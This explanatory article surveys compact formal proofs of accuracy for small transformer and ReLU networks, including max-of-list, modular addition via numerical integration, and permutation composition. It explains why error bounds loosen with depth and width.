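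The pure sequences avoid a bound of 0% because they keep the largest number in the input and use the network's real attention scores. A more obvious proof would assume that all the attention goes to the token that does the most harm, since a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. That proof gives a bound of 0%, because a network that puts no attention on the largest number will get the answer wrong.

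Token position also affects the logits, so for each pure sequence the computation uses the worst position effect and considers two arrangements of the tokens. The researchers prove that these two are enough to cover the worst order. Counting the loops in their algorithm gives 178,816 cases to check instead of 16.8 million inputs.

The last step counts the inputs covered by the cases that pass. For example, in one group of sequences the largest number is 41, the last number is 40, and two of the first three positions hold numbers smaller than 41. Each of those two positions can hold any of the 41 numbers from 0 to 40. If the network passes the pure-sequence check with 39 of these numbers, it is right on every sequence that fills the two positions from those 39. That is 3 × 39² = 4,563 of the group's 5,043 sequences, where the 3 counts the possible positions of the largest number. The two numbers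 that fail exclude almost 10% of the group, because the proof doesn't cover any sequence with either of them in those positions.

The cubic proof certifies 95.3% of inputs on average, using about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations. Gross and colleagues compare it with a baseline that requires no understanding of the network, in which they run the network on some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong. The baseline's bound rises in proportion to the computation. With as many operations as the cubic proof, it would cover far less than 0.1% of the inputs.

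Gross told Filan that this step of the proof requires only one insight about the mechanism, that the network finds its answer by attending to one token. The proof treats everything else as error. It doesn't use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number, and it doesn't need to explain how the network recognizes size, because the attention scores come from the table.

### What a bound of 0.953 leaves out

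The cubic proof fails to certify about 4.7% of inputs, or roughly 790,000. The average network makes only about 13,000 mistakes, so it is right on about 98% of the uncertified inputs.

Much of this loss probably comes from near ties such as [40, 41, 40, 40]. To save time, the computation finds the strongest wrong answer separately for each token and for the direct path, then adds the results as if these were all the same answer. In the network the researchers studied most closely, attention on a number usually puts that number at least 7 logits ahead of its closest rival. If the lead for 41 is exactly 7, the correct answer gains 0.534 × 7 ≈ 3.7 logits in the calculation, while the 40s count against it by 0.466 × 21.7 ≈ 10.1 logits. The computed margin is then about −6.4, even before any deduction for the direct path, so the proof cannot certify the input. But the rival 7 logits behind 41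 is probably not 40, so no single wrong answer would benefit from both effects.

Someone who mostly compares nearly equal numbers therefore can't rely on the 95.3% figure, because the proof may certify few of their inputs.

### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

A proof with fewer than 64³ steps cannot go through every combination of a largest number, a last number and a third number. Gross and colleagues built 100 of these sub-cubic proofs by combining ten ways of bounding the errors in the attention scores with five ways of treating the direct path, each with and without a step they call the "mean+diff trick".

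These proofs use a gap g for each combination of largest number m, last number and count of smaller numbers, instead of checking each third number separately. One worst-case check covers all sequences in which every smaller number is at least g below m, and the proof counts the remaining sequences as wrong. Finding good gaps can take a long search, but the search doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to list the gaps and verify them. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the gaps needed were typically between 1 and 5, and using them means counting about 6.9% of inputs as wrong from the start.

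The sub-cubic proofs also handle separately quantities that the cubic proof handles together. For example, they can use the direct path's worst value over all last tokens in every case, instead of looking up its value for each case's last token. The deduction is then often larger than necessary.

The mean+diff trick recovers some of what this separation loses. Suppose a margin is the sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each of x, y and z can take 64 values. Finding the exact minimum requires trying 64³ = 262,144 combinations. Minimizing f and g separately requires only 2 × 64² = 8,192, but may use different values of y for f and g. In the earlier example of two effects that cancel, f is close to y and g is close to −y, with y between 0 and 10, so the separate minimums add up to about −10.

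The trick is to average g over z, which leaves a quantity ḡ(y) that depends only on y, and to move that average across:

min (f + g) ≥ min (f + ḡ) + min (g − ḡ)

Each minimum on the right still involves only two variables. In the example, f + ḡ is close to zero because the two large effects now cancel, and g − ḡ is close to zero because g hardly depends on z. If f and g differ from y and −y by at most 0.1, the right side is at least −0.4. The inequality is true for any f and g, but it helps only if we know which variable g mostly depends on. The mechanistic explanation shows that the attention scores depend mainly on the number receiving attention and very little on the last token, so averaging over last tokens loses little. The sub-cubic proof certifies 70.2% of inputs with the trick and 34.9% without it.

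Other proofs replace the score table with something simpler. A table has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 128 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables of decreasing size. For the score table, the largest of these tables is about 620 times as large as the next. It captures the mechanism because its row numbers are almost constant and its column numbers rise with t, so the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number.

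The proof must still bound the part of the table that the approximation leaves out. To do this, the researchers rely on the fact that the answer depends only on differences between entries in the same row. If the remainder is a product of two matrices, A and B, then no difference within row r of the product can exceed the sum, over k, of |A(r, k)| times the largest difference within row k of B. This sum takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices, and it often gives a tighter bound than the singular values do. When they approximated the direct path in this way but left out this refinement, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof then probably covers only inputs that repeat one number four times, since there are 64 of these and the network copies all but about seven of the numbers correctly.

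The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues round the operations and the unexplained dimensions to the nearest power of 2.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
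| Simplified direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Both simplified | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest method for scores | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Cheapest method for scores and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The number of operations grows most slowly with network size for the method in the last row. At this size, it saves almost nothing, since all the sub-cubic proofs take between two and four million operations. The two methods with the slowest growth never multiply out the matrices behind the score table, so the worst-case errors from the separate matrices build up enough to cut the bound by about half.

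No proof in the table compresses the copying table V. The researchers could not bound its behavior without computing all 4,096 entries. They suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the matrices behind it copy 64 different numbers using only 32 dimensions.

### Counting what a proof does not explain

Gross and colleagues try to measure how much understanding a proof uses by calculating its unexplained dimensionality, shown in the last column of the table. This is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behavior completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. They separate the parts of the network whose workings the proof uses from those it treats as black boxes, then count how many numbers each black box produces across all its possible inputs. A black box that turns each of 64 tokens into two numbers has 128 dimensions.

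Brute force treats the whole network as a black box that maps each of 2²⁴ inputs to 64 logits, which gives 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof uses the network's division into five tables but treats the contents of each table as given. Three of the tables have 4,096 entries each and the other two have 256 each, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

That total is larger than the network's 8,320 weights. Gross explained to Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. For that purpose, it can be useful to expand the weights into larger tables that are easier to reason about.

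Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to take fewer operations. The researchers call this correlation suggestive and conclude that short proofs need mechanistic understanding. But some of the correlation is built in, because a proof with large black boxes has to work through more entries. There are also exceptions. The proof that takes the fewest operations has more unexplained dimensions than some proofs that take more operations.

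The researchers also used the proofs to study the mechanism. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the last token. They acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

### Faithful explanations and tight bounds

The 151 networks follow the mechanism to different degrees, so Gross and colleagues could test whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. They measured faithfulness for the attention scores by dividing the size of the largest rank-one part of the score table by the size of the next largest. A higher ratio means the scores are closer to depending only on the size of the numbers. They then compared networks under the same type of proof to keep proof length fixed.

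Networks with higher ratios had tighter bounds. The relationship was clearest for the proofs that limit the remainder by its largest singular value, where the best-fitting line is

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, so a network one standard deviation more faithful has a bound about 0.026 tighter. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness among these proofs. In the networks with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, it accounts for 22% to 42%.

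This is weaker support for the general claim than it may appear. These proofs deduct √2 times the largest singular value of the remainder, and the ratio has nearly the same quantity in its denominator, so a higher ratio should tighten the bound almost automatically. Still, the result shows that the deduction matters in practice. For an average network, it allows for an error of about 3.3 in the difference between two attention scores. The largest number must exceed another by almost three to gain that much in score, so when the two are closer than that, the deduction can cancel the largest number's whole advantage.

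### Lists too long to enumerate

With only four numbers in a list, a network can be tested on every possible input. To see whether the proofs also work where such brute force isn't possible, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, on longer lists and in one case on a larger vocabulary, and reused the same proofs. The accuracies in the third column are exact for the first row, but the researchers had to estimate the others from samples.

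| Task | Possible inputs | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers below 64 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 0.702 |
| 5 numbers below 64 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 2²⁶ | 0.705 |
| 10 numbers below 64 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 2²⁸ | 0.674 |
| 10 numbers below 128 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 2³¹ | 0.622 |
| 20 numbers below 64 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 0.995 | 0.884 | 2²⁹ | 0.561 |

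The proof in the last row covers all 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ lists of 20 numbers, more than any computer could check one by one. The cubic computation takes about 2²⁹ operations, or 540 million, and the proof ran in under two minutes. Brute force would need 2⁹¹ times as many operations even if checking each list took only one. The researchers estimate that it would actually take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

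It is so short because the number of cases grows slowly with the length of the list. A pure sequence contains at most three different numbers at any length, so a longer list only adds more possible counts of each. The same count of loops as before gives about 1.6 million cases for twenty numbers, compared with 179,000 for four.

The bound gets looser as the lists get longer. One reason is that a longer list is more likely to include a number for which the pure-sequence check fails, and the proof can't guarantee a correct answer on a list with even one such number. A long list also tends to contain several numbers close to the largest, which take attention away from it.

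Sampling is better than the proof for estimating average accuracy alone. If a network is right on 99.5% of lists, 10,000 random tests will usually give its accuracy to within about 0.14 percentage points, whereas the proof guarantees only 88.4%. Both figures assume that all lists are equally likely. In a random list of 20 numbers, the largest is almost always close to 63, and only about one list in a million consists entirely of numbers below 32. A network could fail on all of those lists with almost no effect on its average accuracy, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably not contain any of them. The cubic proof checks lists whose largest number is 20 separately from lists whose largest number is 63, so it can certify lists of small numbers that random tests would almost never include.

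## Small networks with nonlinear layers

The network that picks the largest number reduces to five tables because it has no MLP layer, but most transformers do have MLP layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly because it computes a relation between tokens, whereas the neurons of an MLP layer are entangled and each responds to unrelated inputs.

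The difficulty in writing a proof is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network takes two numbers from 0 to 58 and adds together a vector for each. If the next layer were linear, each number would affect the logits independently, and two tables with 59 × 59 entries would describe the whole network. With ReLU, the two effects can't be computed separately and then added. A neuron that receives 3 from the first number and −2 from the second outputs 1, but it would output 3 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone. A complete table therefore needs an entry for every combination of first number, second number and answer. This table has 205,379 entries and is the same as a record of running the network on every input.

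Adding nonlinear layers makes shorter proofs harder to find. Without nonlinear steps, any number of m × m matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix with m² entries. With a ReLU between them, k matrices can't be combined this way, so all km² entries remain. Softmax is also nonlinear, but an attention head always outputs a weighted average, and the proofs for the network that finds the largest number relied on that property. A ReLU layer has no such general property, so a shorter proof has to come from understanding what its neurons compute together.

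### Numbers as angles

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such an understanding in networks that add modulo 59. Sums start again from zero at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. Its attention is fixed to give both numbers equal weight, which leaves the MLP layer to combine them. Yip and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs until it was right on all of them.

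Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task place the numbers on circles, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. A number a becomes the point at angle ka, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka). Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency, which is how many times the points go around the circle as a runs from 0 to 59. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. At each frequency, the calculation has four steps:

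1. The network represents a and b as points on the circle.
2. It averages the two points. Their midpoint lies at the angle k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the center.
3. The MLP layer doubles the angle to k(a + b). Doubling also removes the ambiguity, because half a turn becomes a full turn.
4. The network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

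With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 12, a shift of five is 60/59 of a turn around the circle, so an answer that is wrong by 5 gets 99.4% of the correct answer's score. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the correct one and gets nearly the lowest possible score. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore separates the correct answer from all the others.

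Earlier researchers had confirmed the third step only by running the MLP layer on every input. They knew that the layer doubled the angle but didn't know how it did so.

### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency k and has its own angle φ in its input weights. Apart from a scale factor that all neurons of that frequency share, the neuron outputs ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It adds this output to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The factor of 2 is almost exact, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

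The logit of c is a sum with one term for each neuron. Each term is like the area of a rectangle. Its width is the neuron's overall strength, and its height is the value of a certain curve at the angle φ. Adding up many narrow rectangles is the standard way to approximate the area under a curve, and with infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

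where φ runs over a full turn, from −π to π. The right side is the score that the network needs.

To see why the identity holds, replace φ by θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. Both factors repeat after a full turn, so it doesn't matter where the turn starts. The first factor is now ReLU(cos θ) and the second is cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which the addition formula splits into

cos 2θ cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(k(a + b − c))

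The sine term integrates to zero because its areas to the left and right of zero cancel. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is ⅔ for every a, b and c. Gross, who also worked on this study, told Filan that the argument largely doesn't depend on the choice of nonlinear function, because the remaining integral only has to be positive.

*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier version of the study, contrasts this account with the common idea that neurons are on-off switches. A single neuron in this network supplies one strip of an area and doesn't detect anything in particular.

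### Bounding the error without running the inputs

The real network has only about a hundred rectangles for each frequency, so its sum differs from the integral. Yip and colleagues bound the difference as follows:

1. They sort the neurons of one frequency by angle and lay their rectangles side by side.
2. They show that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2. At a distance x from a neuron's angle, the curve can therefore differ from the top of the rectangle by at most 2x, which limits the error in each rectangle's area.
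3. They add up these limits.
4. They add an allowance for output angles that are not exactly double the input angles. For each neuron, it is the width of the rectangle times the discrepancy.
5. They divide the total by the average size of the integral to get a relative error.

None of these steps uses a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input. It takes a few operations per neuron, whereas running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations.

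Yip and colleagues write the ReLU function as x/2 + |x|/2 and apply the calculation only to the |x|/2 term. The x/2 term is linear, so tables can describe it. The |x|/2 curve repeats every half turn, so they can make the rectangles narrower by interleaving those from the two halves of the circle. At frequency 12, this lowers the bound from about 0.86 to 0.70.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
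| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Assuming that the integral is zero would give a relative error of 1, so the bounds are not vacuous. But they are more than ten times the actual errors, which Yip and colleagues measured by running the network on every input. The proof assumes that every rectangle errs in the same direction, while in the trained network positive and negative errors mostly cancel. Gross told Filan that the researchers know which angles the network uses, but not why those angles approximate the integral so well. Without knowing why, they can't account for the cancellation in a short proof.

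Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. They calculated bounds only for the 100 networks in which every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those networks have 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the actual errors were below 0.1 in 295 of them. The median bound for those 295 was about 47% of the average size of the integral. The researchers selected the 295 cases by measuring the error on every input, so the median doesn't show how well the method would work on a network that nobody could test in full. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that other training settings can also produce different mechanisms.

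### From the layer's error to the network's answer

These bounds limit the error of the MLP layer but do not by themselves prove that the network answers correctly. A rough calculation shows that they are too loose in at least one case. Suppose that a and b are equal, so that the midpoint is on the circle itself, and that the four frequencies have equal weight. On a scale where each frequency contributes at most 4/3, the correct answer scores about 2.8 higher than the next-highest answer, which is off by 19. The four error bounds add up to about 1.9 on the same scale. The proof would fail because the margin has to exceed twice the error, or about 3.7. The margin would be large enough if the measured errors replaced the bounds, since twice their sum is about 0.3.

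The calculation leaves out the linear half of ReLU, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the biases, and the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP layer. A complete proof would also have to cover these, and Yip and colleagues list them as future work.

At least one of the omitted parts matters. When a = 30 and b = 3, their points at frequency 12 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the center and the four-step calculation gives every answer nearly the same score. The formula that includes this distance should therefore describe the network's logits well, but it accounts for only 86% of their variation, while a formula without the distance accounts for 98%.

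Yip and colleagues trace the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. This frequency adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)). When the two points are opposite, −cos(k(a − b)) is close to 1, so the term raises the correct answer's score where the main calculation is weakest. Researchers who considered only the main frequencies would have predicted a weakness that the network largely compensates for.

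### Combining two shuffles

The modular addition proof works because a circle looks the same from every starting point. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, uses a related symmetry in networks that combine shuffles. A shuffle is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing y and then x. The 14,400 possible pairs make up the whole input domain.

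Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same 40% of these pairs. Each network has 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds a number for x to a number for y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer z.

Two research groups had explained these networks in contradictory ways. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and uses its ReLU neurons to multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues proposed instead that each neuron responds alike to all the shuffles within certain families, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found that both groups had identified real patterns in the weights, but neither had explained how the neurons together produce the correct answer.

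The new explanation is easiest to follow in its simplest form. Each of the five places has a height, which is just a number, and the network has a neuron for every ordered pair of places (q, p). The neuron compares two heights:

- the height of the place from which x moves an object to p
- the height of the place to which y moves the object at q

The neuron outputs the difference if the first height is greater, and zero otherwise. Its output weights then lower the score of every answer that moves an object from q to p, relative to the other answers.

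Suppose the correct answer moves an object from q to p. Then y moves it from q to some intermediate place, and x moves it from there to p. Both heights belong to that intermediate place, so the neuron outputs zero and the correct answer never gets a penalty.

Every wrong answer gets a penalty. Each object has two heights to compare, that of the place where y puts it and that of the place from which x would move it to its position in the wrong answer. Across all five objects, these are the same five heights in a different order. If no two places have the same height, at least one object would therefore have to be higher than it is, and the neuron for that object's move lowers the wrong answer's score. With heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a wrong answer that only confuses the places with heights 3 and 4 gets a penalty of 1, and worse confusions get larger penalties.

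Each answer's penalty depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. Changing x and y changes which answer gets which penalty, but the list of penalties stays the same. The correct answer therefore outscores the next-best answer by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs.

In the actual weights, the places are five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and the heights are their positions along one direction. The trained networks combine several such circuits, some with more than five points, and often include a smaller circuit that tracks whether a shuffle equals an even or odd number of swaps.

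This also explains why networks learn one matrix representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled readers of the 2023 study. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### The verifier and its results

The verifier takes the weights and a description that assigns each neuron its place in a circuit. It has four steps:

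1. It uses the description to build an idealized model that follows the mechanism exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized model's margin. Because of the symmetry, a single run on one pair gives the margin for all of them.
3. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized model's.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. Their share of the 14,400 pairs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

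The third step is short because it doesn't calculate all 120 logits. It measures the total difference between the two models' neuron outputs for a pair and multiplies this by the largest total weight connecting the neurons to any one answer. This product is a worst case because it assumes that the neurons' errors all add up against the same answer. A similar product accounts for the differences in the output weights.

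For each of 14,400 pairs, brute force multiplies 128 neuron outputs by their weights for each of 120 answers, which takes about 221 million multiplications in total. The verifier avoids the factor of 120, although its other computations offset most of that reduction at this size. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Unlike the proofs for the largest-number network, it still has to go through every pair of shuffles. Wu and colleagues also derive a looser limit that can be computed without going through every pair.

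Neither time includes the search for the description. Wu and colleagues ran an automatic search several times for each network and kept the description with the highest bound. Keeping the highest bound could not produce a false one, because the verifier is sound.

| Networks | Share of the 100 | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50.4% |
| Those that fit the new explanation | 55% | 91.7% |
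| All, using the coset explanation | 100% | 0% |

About half of the networks have a bound near 100% and the rest have a bound of 0%, so almost none are close to the mean of 50.4%. The 55 networks that fit the explanation account for practically the whole mean, since their average bound is 91.7% and 0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%.

The results were worse for other sets of shuffles. The explanation failed to fit 48% of the networks trained on shuffles of four objects, and 78% of those trained on the 60 shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the networks' log-loss but got no meaningful result.

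### Proofs and interventions as tests of an explanation

The 0% bounds led Wu and colleagues to re-examine networks they had thought they understood. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate and had the patterns that the two earlier groups had described, so neither tests nor those patterns distinguished the 45 that didn't fit the new explanation. In some of these, the heights of the places differed between neurons of the same circuit. In others, some pairs of places had no neuron. Either defect breaks the symmetry, which makes the verifier's second step invalid. Networks with inconsistent heights also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that their training had reached a poorer solution.

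Experiments on the networks had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions, which Wu and colleagues repeated on networks trained to add modulo 53. The coset explanation cannot be true of those networks, because cosets divide a set into families of equal size. Since 53 is prime, the only options are one family of 53 numbers or 53 families of one. The table shows the average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

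| Intervention | Shuffles of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The two columns agree closely, so results like these could not have shown that the shuffle networks use cosets. The last row is an example. In the shuffle mechanism, the linear half of ReLU sums to zero across the neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the useful half and leaves the answer unchanged. Any mechanism in which the linear half cancels would pass the same test. Exchanging the two inputs' weights will also damage almost any network that has learned different weights for them.

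The interventions were still worth doing, because a different result could have ruled out the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues conclude that a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, while a successful one is weaker evidence for it. A proof, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation if it gets a tight bound from a short calculation, but weak evidence against it if the bound is vacuous.

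Causal scrubbing, another common experiment, has a different weakness. Researchers randomize everything that their explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network's behavior stays the same. Gross told Filan that an explanation that treats the whole network as relevant always gets a perfect score. A proof based on that explanation would be as long as a brute-force proof, so a measure that includes proof length would reveal the problem. Gross still thinks well of causal scrubbing and expects that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like it.

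Proofs are also stricter because they have to account for everything that might interfere with the mechanism. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. The explanation has to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers rarely try to show that nothing interferes with a mechanism, and intervening on sampled inputs can't prove it.

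Researchers disagree about how much a failed proof reveals about an explanation. The slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, on Gross's website, conclude from a failure to find a compact proof that researchers lack mechanistic understanding. The loose bounds for modular addition fit this view, since Gross could name what the researchers did not understand. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about the 0% from the coset explanation, because no formal procedure exists for translating an informal explanation into a proof, and the translation may be wasteful.

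The coset verifier shows how that can happen. The explanation specifies which shuffles a neuron treats alike but leaves many weight values open, and the verifier assumes harmful values for those. It also groups the 14,400 pairs by their correct answer and compares the margin for each answer with the largest error on any of its 120 pairs, so one bad pair is enough to disqualify all 120. The idealized models had positive margins, but the error limits were far larger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been unnecessary. The 0% result shows that this proof failed, but a better one might support part of the coset explanation.

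In both studies, the researchers could run every input in seconds and knew before writing any proof that the networks were almost always right, so the proofs revealed no new behavior. The proofs tested whether knowledge of a ReLU layer can shorten a proof, and the researchers learned more about the mechanism while working on them.

Some of the work carries over to other networks. Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding errors in matrix products, which he had thought might be specific to the largest-number task, turned out to be exactly the same in both of these studies. The mathematics of integrals and shuffles is harder to reuse, and Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labor-intensive.

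*Interactions between crosscoder features* replaces that mathematics with a general assumption that, on each input, a single feature (a pattern of internal activity that represents something) dominates each neuron. It treats the other features' contributions as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories, the dominant feature supplied only about 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. The researchers could raise this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy by changing how they trained the description of the features. The method gives non-vacuous bounds for single MLP layers of this model.

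## Why the bounds weaken in deeper and larger networks

Proving that an idealized model gives the right answers is usually quick. Gross told Filan that essentially all of a compact proof goes into error terms, which limit how far the real network can depart from the model. Those limits get looser with each step of the computation, so a bound that is useful for one layer can be too loose for a whole network.

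In the layer-by-layer calculation described earlier, an error bound of ε becomes Kε + δ after the next layer, so the bound can grow quickly with depth. Suppose the description of each layer is off by at most 0.01, and each layer can at most double the error it receives. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After eight layers it is 2.55, which is too large for a proof with a margin of 3.0, and after twelve it is 41. The real error may stay far smaller, because a layer doubles an error only if the error lies in the direction that the layer magnifies most.

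### One leftover term in the largest-number network

Gross and colleagues examined the table of attention scores in the network that finds the largest number in a list. The table is the product of four matrices: one that embeds the last token (64 by 32), two inside the attention head (32 by 32), and one that embeds the token receiving attention (32 by 64). Each matrix contains one or two strong patterns, and the rest looks like random noise.

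The researchers split each embedding matrix into two rank-one parts and a remainder, and each matrix inside the head into one rank-one part and a remainder. Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. All but one contain a rank-one part, so they take little compute to calculate exactly. The other, the product of the four remainders, is structureless noise, meaning it is small, has no known pattern and has little effect in practice. Gross told Filan that he thinks the network performs better if the rank-one part of the score table replaces the whole table.

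A proof still has to put a limit on the leftover. Attention depends on differences between scores in the same row, so the quantity to bound is the largest difference within any row. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, it is 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftover is worth about a quarter of the difference between a 40 and a 41. (The increase of 1.236 given earlier is the same quantity after the head divides every score by √32.)

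The table lists each method's result for this quantity. The last column converts each bound into the difference between two numbers in the list that would have the same effect on the scores.

| Method | Bound | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Twice the largest entry | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, applied once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
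| Largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, applied at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

The first two methods require multiplying out all four matrices. The largest entry of the product is about 1 in absolute value, so no two entries can differ by more than about 2. This bound is simple, but it saves almost no computation.

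The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere subtracts one entry of each row from another. That vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the largest singular value. Here the largest singular value is about 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. The bound is loose because it covers every vector of length √2, including many that don't correspond to a difference between two entries.

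A faster method takes the largest singular value of each remainder separately. These are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product times √2 is about 43. This calculation assumes that each matrix stretches vectors most in the same direction as the next one does. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, is even faster to compute, but it treats the stretching in all 32 directions as if it happened in one. It would give a bound of about 17 for the finished product, while multiplying the norms of the four separate remainders gives 2,732.

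The researchers also used the row-difference method for the direct path. If they first multiply some of the matrices together and then apply the method once, the bound is 7.94, or 5.67 after removing two rank-one parts from all four matrices. Applying the method at every multiplication avoids multiplying any two of the large matrices, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but the bound rises to 97.

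Proofs for large networks would need to use much less computation than brute force, which goes through all the weights again for every data point. Gross described the ideal to Filan as a proof that goes through the weights once and the data once.

With an allowance of 97, a proof about the largest-number network cannot rule out that the head attends more to a 28 than to a 41. In about 60% of random lists of four, some smaller number is within 13 of the largest. When Gross and colleagues switched from the partly multiplied version to the one that needs the least computation, the proved accuracy for the same network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

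### Why ignorance forces the worst case

The bound of 97 is 52 times the largest measured difference, 1.85, mostly because the bound ignores plus and minus signs. Each entry in the product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the signs are random, the terms largely cancel, and the sum is about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large as a typical term. The bound allows for all the signs agreeing, which would make the sum 32 times as large. With random signs, it would therefore be too large by a factor of about 5.7 for each multiplication, or about 180 for the three multiplications here. The measured factor is only 52, probably in part because 1.85 is the largest of many thousands of differences rather than a typical one.

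The factor grows with the network's width. With 4,096 dimensions instead of 32, it would be 64 per multiplication, and ten multiplications in a row would make the bound about 10¹⁸ times too large.

A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the signs are mixed. Multiplying out the matrices shows this by calculation. Any method that uses less computation needs a reason why the errors cancel, and the researchers have none. They know only that the remainders look random, which isn't enough for a proof, because remainders that look random separately can still produce errors that don't cancel when multiplied.

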